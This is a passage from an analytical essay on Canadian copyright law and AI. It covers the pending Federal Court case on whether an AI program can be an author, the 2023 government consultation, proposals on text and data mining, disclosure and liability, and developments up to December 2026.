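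The Canadian case still had no hearing date in April 2026. In June the Court allowed Music Publishers Canada to intervene, and the association filed its submissions on 15 July (Music Publishers Canada, 2026). It wants the Court to hold that only humans can be authors and to assess AI-assisted works case by case. Lenczner Slaght expected a decision in 2026, but no report of one had appeared by early December.

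The Court could also resolve the case without deciding who can be an author. The Act lets an "interested person" seek a correction, and *Does Being Interested In Whether AI Can Be An Author* (2026), a post on the Excess Copyright blog, questions whether CIPPIC qualifies.

Under the scholars' amendments, the program RAGHAV could not be an author, but the question of whether Sahni had done enough to be one would remain open. The registry would still not have to examine applications, so the next applicant could leave the program's name off the form.

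### Uncertainty, tools and investment

Joel Blit, an economist at the University of Waterloo, said in ISED's 2023 consultation that the line between AI-assisted and AI-generated work is hard to draw. Music Publishers Canada replies that courts already decide how much skill and judgment a person contributed. That is true, and copyright has always depended on uncertain lines, including the one between an idea and its expression. But in past cases, judges could usually assume that a person had produced the whole work. A human-authorship rule also gives people a reason to hide their use of AI, and those who relied on it most are unlikely to label their work honestly.

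BSA, a trade association of software companies, objected in the same consultation that a narrow rule might discourage people from using AI tools. The scholars' wording is less narrow than this suggests, because an engineer who designs a program and revises the generated code would still have copyright in that contribution. The employer could also keep the code secret or control its use by contract. The objection is stronger for freelance illustrators, whose clients may refuse to pay for pictures that competitors can copy.

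Supporters of protection also argue that someone has to pay for AI-generated works. ITIF told the 2021 consultation that whoever owns the AI system should own its output. Racine (2020), in *Fostering Expressive Knowledge*, bases an economic case for protection on the Supreme Court's account of copyright as a balance. A group of professors including Shlomit Yanisky-Ravid and Lawrence Lessig urged the U.S. Supreme Court to allow copyright in AI-generated works. They warned that the United States could otherwise lose investment and talent to places with clearer protection, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Press SCOTUS to Affirm Copyright Protection for AI-Created Works* (2025).

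CIPPIC's point that machines need no incentive does not answer this argument, which concerns the people who finance the machines. A better answer is that developers already earn money by selling access to their systems, and each additional picture costs them very little. An expensive production, such as a feature film made with AI, will normally involve enough human writing, selection and editing to qualify for copyright anyway. The case for a new right would be stronger if its supporters could identify valuable works that nobody makes without it.

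### The British rule

Britain has protected computer-generated works since 1988. If a work has no human author, section 9(3) of Britain's copyright statute treats the person who made the arrangements necessary for its creation as the author. Protection lasts 50 years from the year the work was made, and the author has no moral rights in it. Ireland and New Zealand have similar rules.

Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Contradictions of computer generated works protection* (2023) calls the British law self-contradictory. One section protects works that have no author, while another protects only original works, and originality comes from an author. Canada's Parliament could avoid this contradiction by exempting such works from the originality test, but the result would closely resemble the special right that the scholars opposed.

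Deciding who made the "arrangements" is also difficult. In *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games* (2006), an English judge decided that the designer of a pool video game, not the player, had made them for the game's images. The developer of a modern image generator built the system but doesn't know about the lighthouse picture, and the customer who requested it did little to create it. In December 2024, the British government began consulting on changes that included removing the protection. Mondaq's *Humans are central to copyright* reports that in 2025 the US Copyright Office decided to keep the requirement of human authorship and rejected special rights in AI outputs.

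*Innovation and Balance*, written for CIPPIC (Keller and Stevens, 2021), advised Canada not to legislate on AI authorship until there was a clear and pressing need. Sahni obtained the Suryast certificate two months later. If the Federal Court rules that authors must be human, the scholars' definition will add little. If it accepts RAGHAV as an author, or leaves the question to Parliament, the need for legislation will be much clearer.

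### Who gains from the public domain

Some of the groups that opposed the scholars on training agree with them on authorship. Access Copyright told ISED in the 2023 consultation that copyright is "exclusively for human creators" and that a machine cannot exercise skill and judgment. Canadian publishers and ADISQ, which represents Quebec's music industry, also supported human authorship and opposed a training exception. In February 2024, a witness from the cultural sector expressed the same view of authorship to a parliamentary committee and added that artists should keep copyright when they use AI as a tool (openparliament.ca, 2024).

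The scholars want the rule to produce more material that anyone can reuse, while owners want it to preserve the value of human work. The rule may disappoint owners. It gives a publisher that needs exclusive rights to a cover a reason to hire an illustrator, but a website that only needs a picture can use a generated one, which everyone else can also use for free.

Requiring human authorship also fits Bannerman's concern with access to knowledge, although this connection is an inference, because the brief's recommendations rest on authorship, originality and the balance of copyright. PIAC (2021), a consumer advocacy group, came closer to making the link when it asked the government to prioritise both a robust public domain and users' access rights.

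Bannerman's history of Canada as a copyright importer suggests a more specific argument. If Canada gave the owners of AI systems ordinary copyright in the outputs, as ITIF proposed, its treaties would probably require it to protect American firms' outputs too. The United States, which requires a human author, would not protect Canadian firms' outputs in return. Canadian users would have to pay foreign owners for a new class of works, much as they already do for books.

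The gain in access is smaller than the term "public domain" suggests. A company does not have to publish what its software generates, and can put it behind a subscription whose terms forbid copying. An AI-generated story without copyright may still reproduce passages from a copyrighted novel. The student in Kazakhstan could freely share an AI-written summary of the $30 paper if someone had made one available, but the summary would help only if it was accurate.

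## The 2023 consultation and Canadian reform since

On 12 October 2023 the Canadian government asked the public about AI and copyright for the second time in just over two years. Generative AI had come into wide use in between. Artists and writers complained that developers trained systems on their work without consent, credit or payment, while AI companies still said the law was unclear. The 2021 consultation had also left gaps. Only 12 of its 38 submissions on AI discussed liability, and many respondents said it was too early to decide who owns AI-generated works. But ISED wrote in the new consultation paper that the policy issues "essentially remain the same", and the brief Bannerman had signed had already addressed two of the three main ones.

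### What the government asked and heard

ISED grouped its questions under four headings. On technical evidence, it asked how developers obtain works and encode them in training datasets, and whether the datasets remain part of a system after training. The questions on text and data mining (TDM) covered existing licences, the scope and safeguards of a possible exception, disclosure of training data, and payment. On authorship, ISED offered the same three approaches as in 2021. On liability, it asked whether the existing tests for infringement were adequate for AI output, what prevents an owner from proving that a system copied a work, and whether the law should say more clearly who is liable.

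The government said it would balance support for AI investment with support for the creative industries. Craig, who had led the 2021 brief, told ISED that this balance left out the public, including people who use works for research, private study or education. The criticism is fair, because ISED mentioned access to creative content elsewhere in the paper but did not make it one of the two objectives. Bannerman's scholarship is mostly about the public's interest in that access.

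The Government of Canada said that about 1,000 people and organisations answered the questionnaire, and it published the 103 responses from organisations and experts. Another 62 people took part in seven roundtables. The government released its summary, the "What We Heard" report, on 11 February 2025, Law360 reported.

Most creators and cultural groups wanted payment for the use of their work in training and the right to refuse it. Many preferred voluntary licences to an opt-out, under which developers may use any work whose owner has not objected. Technology companies and other user groups wanted the law to confirm that text and data mining does not infringe copyright. A few participants from various backgrounds were open to a narrower exception for research or the public interest. There was broad support for human authorship and for disclosure of training data, though technology companies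 objected to listing everything they use. Participants disagreed on liability. About half of those who discussed the existing tests for infringement thought they were adequate.

Most respondents were individual creators and few came from technology companies, so the results do not measure public opinion, and the amount of opposition to an exception partly reflects who replied. The agreement on human authorship is more informative because both groups shared it, and it favours the scholars' position.

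The government also heard from a small number of Indigenous participants. Some pointed out that copyright assumes an individual owner, while many Indigenous cultures are communal, so payment might sometimes need to go to a community. They also feared that AI systems would blend the expression of different peoples into stereotypes. The scholars' exception would give a community no way to refuse, but under an ordinary licence, payment might go to the wrong person. This part of the consultation is the most closely related to Bannerman's 2016 book, which examines how far the international copyright system included Indigenous peoples.

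The report contained no draft legislation. The government promised to "consider options" on TDM and to examine whether human authorship needed any intervention. The Quebec licensing agency Copibec titled its response *A long-awaited report, but no concrete action* (2025).

### Whether Bannerman took part

Bannerman does not appear to have taken part in the 2023 consultation. ISED published the submissions in alphabetical order, and the list for A and B has no entry in her name. Craig wrote a submission alone, rather than as a joint follow-up to the joint brief, and did not mention Bannerman in it.

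There is no evidence that she added her name to a group's submission, was one of the hundreds of individuals whose answers the government did not publish, or attended a roundtable, where the government promised not to attribute anyone's remarks. She could still have done any of these.

Bannerman also takes no position on AI training or AI authorship in any known article, interview or testimony. In an article for J-Source, a journalism website, she asked whether the government was picking the wrong place to start regulating algorithms, which is a different subject. Her 2026 article on middle powers mentions AI provisions but does not specify them.

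Craig urged the government in 2023 to keep using the joint brief as a guide, arguing that its signatories had already understood generative AI when they wrote it. ChatGPT had therefore not changed Craig's mind, but any of the other 13 signatories may have reconsidered, so the 2021 brief remains the last known statement on the subject that Bannerman signed.

### Payment, disclosure and liability

The brief is clear on the main questions about training and authorship but much less helpful on payment, disclosure and liability. Craig answered questions on all three in 2023, but only on Craig's own behalf.

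The brief comes closest to answering ISED's question about what payment would be appropriate for the use of each work, because someone who relies on an exception normally owes nothing. Craig replied that owners have no right to such a payment, and that nobody could work out how much one novel had contributed to a model trained on a vast collection.

Craig thought it "much more compelling" to impose a levy or tax on companies that provide generative AI and give the money to cultural funds. The Toronto company would then pay into a fund for writers whether or not it had used a particular novel, while a university group mining novels for research could be exempt. Parliament could combine such a levy with the brief's exception, but a novelist who objected to the training still could not stop it. The Coalition for the Diversity of Cultural Expressions, a Canadian cultural lobby, told ISED that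 permission was as important as payment, particularly where the output might replace the original work.

The coalition wanted developers to publish records of the copyrighted works they had used. Craig considered this unworkable, since a dataset may hold billions of texts, photographs and videos, each with its own author and owner, but accepted that there might be good reasons for more general transparency rules. The coalition said that developers already keep the information, and cited OpenAI's 2019 list of the thousand most common web domains in GPT-2's training data. That list shows that a developer can name its sources, but doing so is much easier than identifying every work and its owner.

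The right duty therefore depends on how the developer obtained its data. The Toronto company bought its novels, so it could easily publish their titles. A company that copied much of the web could name the websites but not the owner of each photograph. The European Union asks developers of general-purpose models for a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training data, which both companies could provide.

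According to Craig, the 2021 brief argued that copyright obstacles to mining encourage developers to be secretive about their data. This argument supports an exception, and the signatories could accept it whether or not they wanted mandatory disclosure.

Liability is harder. A customer might ask the Toronto company's assistant for a sea story and receive a chapter of the novel, almost word for word. The copyright owner would have to prove that the infringer had access to the novel, that the copy came from it, and that a substantial part was reproduced. Proving access is difficult if the company keeps its training data secret. Some participants proposed that courts should presume access whenever AI output resembles an existing work. This would help the novelist without forcing every developer to publish a complete list of its training data.

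The owner would also have to decide whom to sue. Craig would look at who controlled the output. That might be the company, if it could have filtered out close copies, or a customer who deliberately prompted the assistant to reproduce the book. It might also be both or neither. Technology companies told the government that users who prompt a system to infringe should be liable. ACT, whose members are small software firms, worried in its reply to ISED about users who unknowingly put infringing output into their own products. The customer who wanted a sea story is in that position. The company chose the training data and can test for copying, so the case for holding it responsible is stronger.

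Craig also identified a possible gap in the Copyright Act. Only a "person" can infringe, so if nobody controlled the output, the chapter might not count as an infringing copy, and someone who then knowingly sold it might also escape liability. Craig suggested amending section 27(2), which covers dealing in infringing copies, to include machine-made copies that would infringe if a person had made them. The change would be small and would not conflict with anything in the 2021 brief, but Bannerman's position on it is unknown. In summarising the 2021 submissions, ISED cited the brief on training and authorship but not on liability.

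### A strategy without copyright

Disclosure rules could have come through a different law, the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which was part of Bill C-27. In November 2023 the innovation minister proposed changes to the act that would have let the government regulate the content used to build AI systems. The bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

That autumn the Commons heritage committee began studying the effects of AI on the creative industries. University Affairs' *Leaders from the creative industries urge Parliament to act* quotes a music industry witness as saying that "nearly every song ever written by a Canadian songwriter" had already been scraped. The claim is plausible, but outsiders can't check it without knowing what developers trained on.

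The government was meanwhile preparing a national AI strategy. It held a 30-day consultation in October 2025 and summarised the results in ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026). ISED used language models to sort the answers. In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, the law professor Teresa Scassa credits ISED with being open about this and notes that human reviewers aimed for at least 90 per cent accuracy. Geist told the Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology in March 2026 that the government had received about 10,000 responses and that its reports emphasised the wrong things (*Evidence*, 2026). Accurate sorting would not resolve that complaint, because officials still choose which themes to stress.

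Geist also repeated his earlier view that it was too soon for copyright legislation on large language models, but that Canada should consider a TDM exception. He wanted a separate AI transparency act that would reveal which works developers had used, so that creators could ask for their removal.

The Standing Senate Committee on Transport and Communications was conducting its own inquiry into AI (*Evidence*, 2026). Dan Brown, a computer scientist who testified there, concluded that training on copyrighted works probably infringes under the current fair dealing rules (University of Waterloo, *Q&A with Professor Dan Brown*, 2026). Brown is not a lawyer, but his conclusion shows that publishers are not alone in doubting the fair dealing defence.

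The government released its AI strategy in June 2026. Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, had promised a year earlier that it would address copyright. The word does not appear in the strategy's 50 pages (Global News, *Canada's AI strategy doesn't mention copyright. Ottawa says 'stay tuned'*). In the last two weeks of the parliamentary sitting, ministers also introduced a privacy bill and a bill to keep children under 16 off social media (Karadeglija, 2026, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*). News and cultural groups pressed the government for a position on copyright (The Canadian Press, 2026, *News, cultural groups want clarity on copyright*).

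Since then, reform has advanced furthest on disclosure. The government held a consultation on AI transparency that closed on 22 September 2026. In *An AI Transparency Act for Canada*, Geist (2026) repeated his call for developers to reveal the works they train on. Bill C-34, now before Parliament, would require labels on synthetic content, but these would not help novelists find out whether software was trained on their books.

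Library and Archives Canada, a federal agency, has also acted without waiting for copyright reform. In October, it changed its policy on ISBNs, the numbers that identify published books, to limit titles created with AI, according to Global News' *Library and Archives Canada cracking down on AI books amid copyright threats*. An ISBN does not confer copyright, so the change does not affect the question of authorship.

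ISED still says the government is considering how to respond to the 2023 copyright consultation. As of early December 2026, there were no reports of a bill to adopt either of the brief's main recommendations.

### The courts and other countries

A court may settle part of the question first. When ISED opened the 2023 consultation, it knew of no Canadian lawsuit over AI training. In November 2024, news organisations including Torstar, Postmedia, the *Globe and Mail*, CBC/Radio-Canada and The Canadian Press sued OpenAI in Ontario for copying their articles. OpenAI argued that the case did not belong in an Ontario court, but in November 2025 a judge allowed it to proceed there, without deciding whether training infringes copyright.

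The publishers also accuse OpenAI of breaching their websites' terms of use. The scholars' exception would have weakened that claim by stopping contracts from forbidding mining.

In the nearest Canadian precedent, *Century 21 v Rogers* (2011), the court found that a company infringed copyright by using a crawler to copy text and photographs from other websites and put them on its own. ISED reasonably doubted that the same analysis would apply to every kind of mining, since the company displayed what it had copied. OpenAI does not publicly display its training copies, so the news case against it could give Canada its first real guidance on whether training is fair dealing.

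Foreign law offers less support for the scholars' exception than it did in 2021. ISED's 2023 paper listed broad exceptions in Japan and Singapore, and an Israeli government opinion that existing law allows most training. Switzerland had a narrower exception for scientific research, and Britain had one for non-commercial research. Australia then ruled out a TDM exception in October 2025. In its March 2026 report on copyright and AI, the British government moved away from its earlier preference for an exception with an opt-out.

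Australia and Britain, whose fair dealing laws are related to Canada's, have both hesitated to adopt an exception, and Canadian publishers can now cite them. Their caution weakens the argument that Canada is falling behind, though it does not show that an exception would do harm. An exception for research alone would be easier to pass. It would have helped the team that had to retract its paper on vaccine hesitancy, but it would not cover the Toronto company's commercial assistant.

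The European Union has a copyright exception for research and a broader one that owners can opt out of. The Coalition for the Diversity of Cultural Expressions told ISED that an opt-out would violate the Berne Convention, because an owner would have to take a formal step to keep control of a work. A similar objection helped defeat Canada's 1889 Act, but the 1931 registration rule survived. The objection is serious, but this history suggests it would not necessarily prevent Canada from adopting an opt-out.
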